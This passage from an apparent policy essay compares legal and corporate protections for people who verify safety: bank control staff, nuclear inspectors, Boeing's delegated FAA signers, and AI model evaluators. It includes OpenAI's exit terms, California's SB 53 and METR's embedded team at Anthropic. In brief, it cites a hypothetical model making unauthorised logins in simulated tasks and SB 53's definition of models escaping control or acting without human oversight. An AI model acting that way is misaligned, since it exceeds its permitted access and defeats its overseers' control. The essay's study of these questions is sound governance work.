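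Bank regulators have written several of these protections into rules for control functions, the departments that check the rest of the bank, such as risk management, compliance and internal audit. Article 92(2)(e) of the main European law, *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), requires banks to pay control staff for meeting their own function's objectives, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". Remuneration 8.1 in the UK's PRA Rulebook has the same requirement and also requires that the pay be enough to attract qualified and experienced people.

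The directive's original Article 76(5) protected only the head of risk management from removal without the consent of the supervisory board, the directors who oversee management. *Directive (EU) 2024/1619 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) added Article 76(6), which extends this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to put the change into national law.

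In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has issued guidelines for those with at least $50 billion in assets. OCC (2023) sets them out in Appendix D to Part 30 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They go further than the European rules on appointment and pay:

| Protection | EU, Directive 2013/36/EU as amended | US, 12 CFR Part 30, Appendix D |
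|---|---|---|
| Removal of the head | Supervisory board must approve first: Article 76(6) | Board or its committee approves: I.E.7(c) for risk, I.E.8(c) for audit |
| Appointment of the head | Article 76 does not require board approval | Board or its committee approves: same paragraphs |
| Pay of the head | Remuneration committee oversees it directly for risk and compliance: Article 92(2)(f) | Board or its committee approves it each year: same paragraphs |
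| Pay of other control staff | Independent of the business they check: Article 92(2)(e) | Function runs its own pay programme: II.C.2(i) for risk |
| Separation from the business | Staff independent of the units they oversee: Article 92(2)(e) | No executive of a business unit oversees the function: I.E.7(d), I.E.8(e) |
| Access to directors | Direct access and reporting: Article 76(6) | Unrestricted access: I.E.7(b), I.E.8(a) |

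The American guidelines may soon cover fewer banks. In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion to focus on the banks that pose the greatest risk (OCC, 2025).

A chief executive who needs board consent to replace a risk officer has to explain why to directors who may already have heard the officer's side. The board can still approve the removal. The consent rule protects only the head of the function, so an analyst two levels down has to rely on the pay rule and on a head secure enough to defend them.

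The European pay rule also suits banks better than AI developers. A bank has many business areas, so it can pay a risk analyst regardless of how the lending department that the analyst checks performs. If an AI company earns most of its money from one family of models, the value of its shares depends on the launch almost as much as a launch bonus would. A stricter European rule for bank directors suits AI developers better. Guidelines reproduced by Better Regulation recommend that supervisory board members receive only fixed pay and no incentives based on the bank's performance. Any exceptional variable pay should reflect how well they did their monitoring work.

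### Borrowing the rules for AI

A company could easily require board consent to replace the officer who oversees its safety policy. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer but does not specify who appoints or removes the officer. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, which the board then approves. A chief executive who wanted looser rules over the officer's objections could try to replace the officer first. Adding one sentence that requires the board to approve the replacement would make this much harder.

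Joint signatures would protect the people below the head. French law requires companies that publish consolidated accounts to have two auditors, who sign a joint report. At an AI company, two evaluators with different managers could sign each serious negative finding. Punishing both evaluators through poor performance reviews would then take two managers, and it would be harder to blame the finding on one difficult employee. The pair might agree on softer wording than either would have used alone, so each should be free to attach a separate opinion.

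Verifiers also need a next job to move into. Under paragraphs II.C.2(g) and (h) of the American bank guidelines, the risk function should attract, develop and keep its own staff and run its own talent management. An AI company could create senior evaluator posts with the same rank and pay as senior researcher posts, and have other verifiers decide who gets them. A small company will have few such posts, and some of its verifiers will still hope for a job in the product group, so they should not need a reference from the manager whose launch they delayed.

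### OpenAI's exit agreements

A verifier who believes the company has suppressed a serious finding can resign and talk about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms could have made this very expensive.

The reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that month. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her account of an agreement that barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual". Some employees had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

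A former employee with $1 million in vested equity could have lost all of it for refusing to keep quiet, making *E* in the earlier calculation as high as $1 million. Few plausible values of the other terms could outweigh that.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. A few days later Vox published company documents containing such provisions. Altman had signed one, dated 10 April 2023, and Gizmodo reported that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and a former head of personnel had signed some as well. His signature makes Altman responsible but does not prove that he knew about the provision, because executives sign many documents they have not read closely.

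On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and to release former staff from existing ones, unless the clause also bound OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), this freed a majority of past employees.

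OpenAI may never have carried out its threat, but departing employees could not count on that when deciding whether to sign. The ban on mentioning the agreement also made it hard for them to consult each other. The terms applied to departing staff generally. OpenAI had used language of this kind for at least a year, and changed the terms within about a week of the first article.

### Exit terms in 2026

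Anthropic's current policy rules out non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If an agreement contains a non-disparagement clause, the clause can't prevent someone from raising such concerns or from disclosing that the clause exists. Allowing that disclosure removes the kind of secrecy that kept OpenAI's terms hidden.

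Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation if they report possible breaches of the policy. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include at least one executive who does not work for the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, a director is among the recipients. The board gets quarterly updates, including on reports that Anthropic could not substantiate. But an evaluator who finds that a model fails a test has not reported a breach, so the promise may not protect them from a poor appraisal that follows.

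A limit on non-disparagement clauses does not cancel a duty of confidentiality. A former evaluator may be free to call a release reckless but still have to keep secret the test results needed to persuade others.

Seven outside experts graded nine AI developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the index urged the company to strengthen its protections because the "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and other suppression of dissent undermined the policy. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for tighter control of AI, but it is fair to distinguish a company's policy from its conduct.

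Meta's best-known dispute of this kind concerns Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director who published a critical memoir in 2025. Meta called the book's accusations false and used an agreement she had signed when she left to obtain an emergency arbitration order that stopped her from promoting it. Wynn-Williams did not test AI models, and a memoir differs from a safety finding. Still, an evaluator at Meta deciding whether to sign a similar agreement knows that the company is willing to enforce one.

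## Legal protection against retaliation

An evaluator who loses a job or a bonus over a negative finding may be able to sue. However, legislators usually write whistleblower laws for people who take a secret to the authorities, and an evaluator who tells a manager that a model failed is only doing their job. American courts once disagreed about whether the law protects employees who report a failure to a manager as part of their job, in cases about two inspectors at nuclear construction sites.

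### Two inspectors, two answers

Robert Mackowiak inspected welds for University Nuclear Systems, a subcontractor at a nuclear plant under construction in Richland, Washington. When he found faulty work, he had to put a red tag on it and file a report, and work could not resume until the company's engineers dealt with the problem. In September 1981 he told NRC investigators about quality problems at the company. On 22 October, the day the investigators presented their concerns to managers, the company moved him to another shift and gave him a written warning about his attitude, which also called him a good inspector. In January 1982 the company dismissed him in a round of layoffs while keeping inspectors with less seniority. His manager then wrote him a strong letter of recommendation.

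The Energy Reorganization Act protected employees who took part in a "proceeding" under nuclear law, or in "any other action" to carry out its purposes. It did not mention reports to an employer. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc.* (1984), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that the Act covered these reports anyway and that employers could not dismiss inspectors "because they do their jobs too well". The judges reasoned that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules give inspectors the freedom to identify problems and a duty to enforce the regulations, so everything an inspector does is in a real sense part of an NRC proceeding.

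Less than six months later, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, reached the opposite result in *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984). Charles Atchison inspected welds at the Comanche Peak plant. He reported defects in welds that were not his responsibility, and a later inspection confirmed some of the defects. He also wrote in a draft report that the plant owner's inspectors were not properly qualified. A senior manager wrote that Atchison "refuses to limit his scope of responsibility", and the company fired him.

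The judges read "action" to mean something like the formal proceedings that the Act listed just before it. They also noted that Congress had expressly protected complaints to employers in its mine safety law but not in this one. Their larger worry was that if the Act protected everything an inspector did for safety, it would also protect every engineer and architect who worked on the plant's design, and employers could not discipline any of them over a technical disagreement. Atchison's case was a poor basis for a rule, because a Labor Department judge had found that he lied on his job application and was a totally unreliable witness.

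The Fifth Circuit probably read the statute more accurately, but its rule worked badly for inspectors. Anyone who wanted protection had to go to the government before telling the employer, whereas a quality programme needs staff to tell the employer first. The Ninth Circuit partly answered the concern that protection would have no limit by protecting only competent inspection work and leaving employers free to dismiss people for other reasons.

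Other authorities mostly agreed with the Ninth Circuit. In *Kansas Gas Electric v. Brock* (1985), a third appeals court described company inspection programmes as the "eyes and ears" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* records that in 1986 the agency told a power company that the same protection applied to internal reports made without contacting the NRC.

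Congress settled the question in October 1992 by protecting reports made to an employer. The U.S. House of Representatives (1992) explained in a committee report that nuclear safety depended on employees being able to go to their employers or regulators without fear, and that harassment remained "all too common" in parts of the industry. According to the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the Fifth Circuit conceded in a 2005 footnote that its holding had been incorrect.

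### Section 211 and the NRC's own rule

The provision is now section 211 of the Act. The U.S. Code's *Energy Reorganization Act* protects people who work for nuclear licence holders, their contractors and subcontractors, the NRC or the Department of Energy, if they:

- tell their employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law;
- refuse to take part in an illegal practice after telling the employer why it is illegal;
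- testify before Congress or in a federal or state proceeding;
- start or assist a proceeding to enforce nuclear law, or help with any other action that serves its purposes.

An employee has 180 days after the reprisal to complain to the Department of Labor. Before 1992 the limit was 30 days, as the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Employee protection* shows. The employee must prove that the protected act was a "contributing factor" in the reprisal, though not necessarily the main one. The employer can still win by showing, with "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway.

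The change in the employer's burden matters in close cases. Suppose a judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed the inspector anyway. Under the ordinary civil standard, which applied to Mackowiak, the company wins because its account is more likely than not. The 1992 rule requires "clear and convincing" evidence. Courts attach no fixed percentage to that standard, but it is well above 60, so the company loses.

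An employee who wins is reinstated with back pay and can recover legal costs. The department may also award compensatory damages. The law gives the department 30 days to investigate and 90 days to issue an order. If it has made no final decision after a year, the employee can take the case to a federal court.

The NRC's rule *Employee protection* (10 CFR 50.7, 2011) also allows it to fine an employer or suspend or revoke its licence. The rule prohibits employment and settlement agreements that discourage people from reporting problems. Employees who report a problem can still be disciplined for legitimate reasons. According to the Department of Labor, the NRC believes it can penalise retaliation against quality staff even if the department has made no finding.

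Employees need a reasonable belief that nuclear safety standards are in question. They do not have to prove that a violation occurred or name the regulation involved. Some courts also require a report to concern safety "definitively and specifically", and verifiers can unknowingly fail to meet this requirement. The Department of Labor describes a 2014 case in which an employee of Energy Northwest had argued with a supervisor about how severe a violation was and which department should fix it. The court refused protection because everyone agreed that somebody would deal with the problem.

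Verifiers often argue about how to grade a finding. If a team lead records unauthorised logins as an "observation" and the evaluator wants them recorded as a failure, a company's lawyer could call it a dispute about labels. The evaluator would be safer writing that the model breaks a named safety requirement than that the grade is wrong.

### Mackowiak's claim under the current law

The Ninth Circuit did not award Mackowiak anything. It sent the case back because nobody had separated the company's legitimate complaints about his attitude from its objections to his reports. Under section 211 as it now stands, his claim would go through these steps:

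1. Deadline. The company dismissed him on 19 January 1982, so he would have until 18 July to complain. For the change of shift the previous October, he would have only until 20 April.
2. Protected act. In December 1981 he filed a report about possible falsification of documents by company staff, which alleges a violation. He had also red-tagged a tool store, without authority, because its attendant was away for half an hour. The judges thought the law probably did not protect that.
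3. Contributing factor. When asked for examples of Mackowiak's bad attitude, his manager cited the report about falsified documents. Few claimants have evidence this direct. Most have to rely on suspicious timing, such as a transfer on the day the NRC presented its concerns.
4. The employer's defence. The company had a real reason for layoffs, since the main contractor had told it to cut about 8 per cent of its workforce. But the union contract protected senior staff of equal ability. The company would therefore need clear and convincing evidence that it would have ranked him below junior inspectors even if he had filed no reports. Its own praise of his work would make this difficult.
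5. Remedy. If he won, he could expect reinstatement, back pay from January 1982 and his legal costs.

The Ninth Circuit ruled 29 months after the dismissal, and the case still had to go back to the Department of Labor.

### The chilled work environment at Watts Bar

Section 211 deals with one employee at a time. The NRC also looks for "chilled" workplaces, where fear of retaliation discourages people from raising safety concerns. It can act on such a finding without first proving that the company punished anyone in particular.

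Watts Bar is a nuclear plant in Tennessee owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility. On 23 March 2016, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told TVA in a letter, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*, that operators at the plant did not feel free to raise concerns. The NRC had found no serious safety violations, but it was worried that people outside the control room were unduly influencing licensed operators. TVA's internal programmes for reporting problems had produced warning signs that managers had not fully acted on. The NRC gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan.

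Since 2009, TVA had been under an NRC order meant to prevent retaliation at its nuclear plants. TVA's *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016) inaccurately indicated that it had finished evaluating how well it was carrying out that order. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017) said that the evaluation was not complete. NRC inspectors also found that TVA had failed to implement parts of the order, and that the weaknesses extended beyond the operations department. TVA accepted that the work environment was chilled and that its managers had helped create it.

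In 2016 the NRC received 34 allegations about TVA's Watts Bar plant, the most for any US plant. TVA's Sequoyah plant was second with 18, and no other company's plant had more than 12. Allegations about Watts Bar rose from about two a month in the first eight months to four a month in the last four, after TVA had begun its improvements. The TVA Office of the Inspector General took this as a sign that the improvements might not last. But a rise in reports can also mean that people who were afraid to speak have started to, so the inspectors' findings are better evidence than the number of allegations.

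After mediation on 9 June 2017, the NRC and TVA agreed that a significant violation had occurred in connection with the chilled environment. The NRC initially issued no penalty, in return for changes at three plants and TVA's head office. According to an NRC violation notice, TVA retaliated on 9 March 2018 against an employee who had raised concerns about a chilled environment.

TVA was fined over its treatment of that employee and one other. Utility Dive reported that TVA's director of corporate nuclear licensing had filed harassment complaints against both employees after they raised concerns. TVA put both on leave and later dismissed one for alleged insubordination. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Fines TVA More Than $600,000 for Discrimination Violations* announced a penalty of $606,942 and an order barring a former vice president from NRC-licensed work for five years. Nuclear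 News' *TVA fined over employee protection violations* (2020) reported that TVA denied all the violations, but the agency imposed the fine in October 2020.

The fine was about half an hour's revenue for a utility that takes in around $10 billion a year. An order against a named executive is likely to worry other managers more. The retaliation took the form of a harassment complaint, which starts a personnel process that looks fair from outside. An evaluator who argues hard for a finding could face a similar complaint about tone.

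### California's SB 53

AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC, which can take away a company's licence. The closest American law to section 211 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, quotes the law's main provisions. The Act applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

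Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, added by SB 53, protects "covered employees". These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by losing control of a model. Most whistleblower laws protect staff in general, but this one is limited to employees with those responsibilities. An evaluator who tests for biological or cyber dangers should qualify. It is less clear whether someone who tests ordinary reliability would. A freelance red-teamer is not an employee and so is not covered.

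Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.
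- The developer has violated SB 53 itself.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who made the report on the investigation every month, and tell officers and directors about reports and responses at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. Anonymity will often give little protection, because if only three people ran a test, their manager can guess who reported the result. In court, the burdens of proof are the same as under section 211.

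SB 53 thus covered reports to a supervisor from the start, which nuclear law did only after an eight-year dispute. But it protects far fewer kinds of report. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example works in California and is a covered employee:

| What the evaluator tells a manager | Danger of catastrophe? | Breach of SB 53? | Protected by section 1107.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model made four unauthorised logins in 3,000 simulated tasks | No | No | Probably not |
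| The same result, and the company is releasing the model although its published framework requires a hold | No | Yes | Yes |
| After four days of testing instead of three weeks, nobody can rule out that the model would help with a biological weapon | Hard to show | Only if the framework promised fuller tests | Doubtful |
| The model gives working instructions for such a weapon, and the company is about to release it without safeguards | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

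Most of an evaluator's negative findings fall in the top row. A nuclear inspector who reports a bad weld usually has stronger protection, because NRC regulations back the requirements the weld must meet. The requirement that an AI system fails to meet may be only company policy. The inspector can also record in a nonconformance report that a part's quality is indeterminate, whereas an AI evaluator's finding of "not shown" is difficult to present as evidence of a specific and substantial danger.

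SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An evaluator's legal protection therefore depends partly on how precisely the company wrote its framework. If the company breaks a promise to hold any model that fails a named test, the evaluator has a breach to report, but a promise to use "holistic judgment" gives them very little to report. Unfortunately, this also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

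An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any state or federal law. It applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", which settles the question that divided the courts over nuclear inspectors. This matters for public employees because the US Supreme Court decided in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect what they say as part of their official duties. But section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't protect the evaluator who has found only four simulated logins.

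### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and publish more detailed frameworks. The added detail should give evaluators more breaches to report. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects New York staff against retaliation. It covers reports to a supervisor, whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. It also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths.

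In the European Union, the Whistleblowing Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. If an employee reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. The protection applies to people whose contracts come under EU law, which leaves out most evaluators at the American companies' head offices. Anyone can use an online tool to report directly to the European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models.

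Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The acts it forbids include negative evaluations and creating a hostile work environment, which are much closer to what a verifier is likely to face than dismissal is. But the promise covers information that reaches the authorities, and verifiers normally report to their managers.

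The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is still a proposal. It would protect reports made inside or outside a company about violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would apply in every state, and employers could not make staff waive its protection by contract. An evaluator would no longer need to foresee 50 casualties, but the four simulated logins might still not count as a substantial danger.

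### What company policies add

A company can protect staff who report findings that the law does not cover. Anthropic published its policy on noncompliance and retaliation in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, reviewed it favourably but raised open questions. The policy covers suspected breaches of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Other company policies, which were unpublished at the time, dealt with other misconduct. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service.

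Reports previously went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concerned that officer's behaviour. This was awkward because the officer also approves releases, so an evaluator who thought a release had broken the policy would have had to report it to one of the people who approved it or accuse the officer personally. Anthropic's current policy largely removes this problem by changing who receives reports.

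AIWI also asked how the policy fitted with Anthropic's other policies, how far it covered research partners and other non-employees, and what legal basis Anthropic had for calling internal reports "protected activity". The last question matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on the policy. If a statute protects the report, the employee can sue under it, but if only the policy does, the employee may have to persuade a court that the policy is a binding promise. Anthropic did commit to monitoring and to internal and external reviews of the system, which AIWI said no other frontier developer had publicly done.

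OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after that year's scandals. By December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published theirs only in fragments or not at all. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, three of the four measures behind the governance grade concerned whistleblowing. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral failed. The institute found no clear reporting channel at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

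A company could extend its protection to ordinary failed tests by adding one sentence to its employment contracts, promising that nobody will suffer for accurately recording the result of an assigned test, whatever the result. The evaluator would not have to prove a violation or a danger. The company could still dismiss someone for careless work, but it would have to show that the work was careless. Putting the promise in the contract would also avoid arguments about whether a policy is binding.

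### How much a later remedy is worth

Employees rarely win these cases. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report financial fraud and uses the same burdens of proof as section 211. In the Act's first three years, 3.6 per cent of claimants won at the initial stage, and 6.5 per cent of those who appealed won on appeal. These figures are old and leave out some successes, since employers may settle the strongest claims. Weak claims, which cost little to file, may also lower the win rate. But Moberly also found that officials had read the law too narrowly and sometimes misapplied it.

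Retaliation cases can take a very long time. Joseph Macktal, who complained about Brown & Root in the 1980s, got a hearing on the merits in February 1996, more than a decade after filing (Fifth Circuit, 1999). Regulators can also withdraw penalties against employers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff Withdraws Violation and Proposed $80,000 Fine Against TVA* (1998) concerned a former nuclear inspector whom TVA had not rehired. The Labor Secretary's office had decided that this was discrimination, but an appeals court sided with TVA, and the NRC dropped the fine two years after proposing it.

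AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In 2021, 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company. Of the retaliation cases the SEC documented, 95 per cent involved people who had done so. The two figures describe different groups, but if they described the same one, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. Some gap would be expected, because a company can't easily punish someone whose report it doesn't know about. Verifiers can't avoid the danger, because reporting internally is their job.

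In the invented calculation of the financial gain from staying silent, the verifier's expected loss from reprisal was $60,000. If the law gave victims a one-in-four chance of recovering everything, that expected loss would fall to $45,000. The verifier would still be $95,000 better off staying silent, compared with $110,000 without the law. The law would help more if it made managers less likely to retaliate. It may do this to some extent, but reprisals that never happen leave no record, so we can't tell from the low success rate of claims how large the effect is.

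Legal protection is likely to deter small reprisals least. Section 211 covers the terms and conditions of employment as well as dismissal, and the Ninth Circuit counted Mackowiak's transfer to less desirable work as discrimination. But an evaluator who is left out of design meetings or loses a promotion to a colleague will find it much harder to build a case, and few people will spend years in court over either.

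Kodama and Chen advise staff to consult a lawyer before making a disclosure, even an internal one. An evaluator can't consult one for every failed test, and may not know until the next appraisal which report has led to retaliation.

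## Verifiers inside the company who answer to an outside body

An evaluator who wins a retaliation case still had to give the finding to an employer with a reason to bury it. Some industries reduce this problem by having people inside the company report their findings to an outside body. A delegated verifier is a company employee who makes findings on behalf of a regulator. A resident inspector works for the regulator and has an office at the company's site. An embedded outside assessor works for an independent organisation invited in by the company.

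| | Delegated verifier | Resident inspector | Embedded outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | The regulator, which may recover the cost through fees | Usually the assessor's own organisation |
| Who directs the work | Company managers, under the regulator's rules | The regulator | The assessor's organisation, within limits agreed with the company |
| Who can dismiss the person | The company; the regulator can also withdraw the authority to make findings | The regulator | The assessor's organisation; the company can withhold access |
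| Who receives the finding | The regulator, often through the company | The regulator, which publishes most inspection reports | The company, then the public after redactions |

Delegated verifiers usually know the product best but have the least protection, because the company still sets their pay. Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known example of the harm this can cause.

### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

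The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, does not have enough engineers to check every drawing and test for a new airliner. Federal law lets it delegate much of this work to qualified private individuals, including the manufacturer's own engineers. They check whether a design or test result complies with the regulations and, if it does, sign on the FAA's behalf.

For decades the FAA appointed these engineers individually and dealt with them directly. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it authorise a whole unit within a company. The company selects and manages the unit's members. Boeing received its ODA in 2009. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw it.

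The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

According to the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published its investigation in September 2020, found that Boeing's delegated verifiers knew of problems they never reported to the FAA:

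- In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Several delegated verifiers knew about this.
- In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system. A delegated verifier agreed.
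- In December 2015 a delegated verifier asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The aircraft went into service with that weakness.

These people formally worked for the FAA when they made their findings, but they spent their days with Boeing colleagues, so telling a colleague about a worry must have felt like telling the right person. The FAA might not have acted on a warning anyway. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, who wanted the MAX's rudder cables better protected in case an engine broke apart.

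### The 2016 survey and the ban on interference

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its delegated verifiers about pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the 523 people in the survey, 39 per cent had perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The figures do not show how many changed a finding, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer. But even those who resisted the pressure had learned that a negative finding was unwelcome.

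Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One of its provisions, 49 U.S.C. 44742, makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with a delegated verifier's work for the FAA. The law counts two things as interference:

- blatant or egregious behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would take as an attempt to influence the verifier improperly;
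- other duties that conflict with the verifier's work for the FAA.

Supervisors who break the rule face a civil fine. Verifiers must report interference to a company office, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA. The Act also gives the FAA the right to approve new members of the unit.

Including conflicting duties was a good idea, because a manager who wants fewer findings can give the verifier too much other work. The ban on blatant behaviour is much narrower. It would cover a supervisor who threatened an evaluator over the unauthorised logins, but probably not one who gave the evaluator a slightly worse appraisal in December.

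In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $6.6 million. About $1.2 million settled two cases in which the FAA alleged, among other things, that the company had put undue pressure on delegated verifiers or interfered with their work. The rest was for failing to keep promises it made in a 2015 settlement.

### What the expert panel found

The 2020 Act also required a panel of experts to review how manufacturers ran their delegated units. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. Boeing had by then reorganised the unit's management, and the panel thought this left fewer opportunities to interfere with verifiers or retaliate against them. But it found that some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and whom to furlough first. The panel also doubted whether Boeing's reporting systems protected the people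 who used them.

Seven years after the survey, and after two crashes and a new law, managers could still punish a verifier through pay, which is much harder for a regulator to protect than the verifier's authority to sign.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most concerned quality control in factories. The FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee from outside the delegated unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply.

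Boeing had 30 days to respond to the proposal. Two weeks after announcing it, the FAA said it would again let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished aircraft. FAA inspectors had issued all of them for the 737 MAX since 2019 and for the 787 since 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, which the FAA said would free its inspectors to watch more of the production line. That is a sensible use of inspectors, but it also returned work to a unit where the FAA had just alleged improper pressure.

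### Resident inspectors

The NRC stations its own employees, called resident inspectors, at nuclear plants, normally at least two per site. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the plant's owner must give them free office space and immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have gone through the usual identity, security and radiation checks. The owner must also ensure that nobody announces an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks for it. Resident inspectors attend plant meetings, read problem reports and walk around the site, and workers can bring them concerns.

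The NRC charges the owner for the inspectors' time, but the owner can't choose, appraise or dismiss them. The Gujarat experiment similarly separated payment from control by paying auditors from a central fund.

Inspectors may still grow too close to a plant's staff. They see them every day, often live in the same small town and may come to share their view of which problems are normal. The NRC therefore limits a posting to seven years and sends in other inspectors from time to time. The drawback of rotation is that a new resident needs months to learn how the plant works.

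An inspector stationed on site may still fail to recognise a problem. According to the Inspector General of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a resident inspector at Davis-Besse had access in 2000 to a report of heavy boric acid deposits on the reactor lid, but the agency did not follow it up. Working for the regulator does not guarantee its support either. Michael Peck, a senior resident inspector for the NRC, wanted Diablo Canyon's reactors shut down, but the agency rejected his finding.

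In a similar case in banking, Carmen Segarra worked inside Goldman Sachs as an examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and concluded that the investment bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra said that managers at the Federal Reserve pressured her to change that finding. They dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months in the job. The New York Fed denied that the finding was the reason, and Segarra lost a lawsuit over her dismissal. AI companies now like to compare their outside assessors with bank examiners, but examiners also answer to managers who can dismiss them.

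### METR inside Anthropic

Outside testers of AI models have traditionally received a nearly finished version shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and that many dangers depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An outsider can't examine the monitoring or procedures through a test account.

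In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into those categories.

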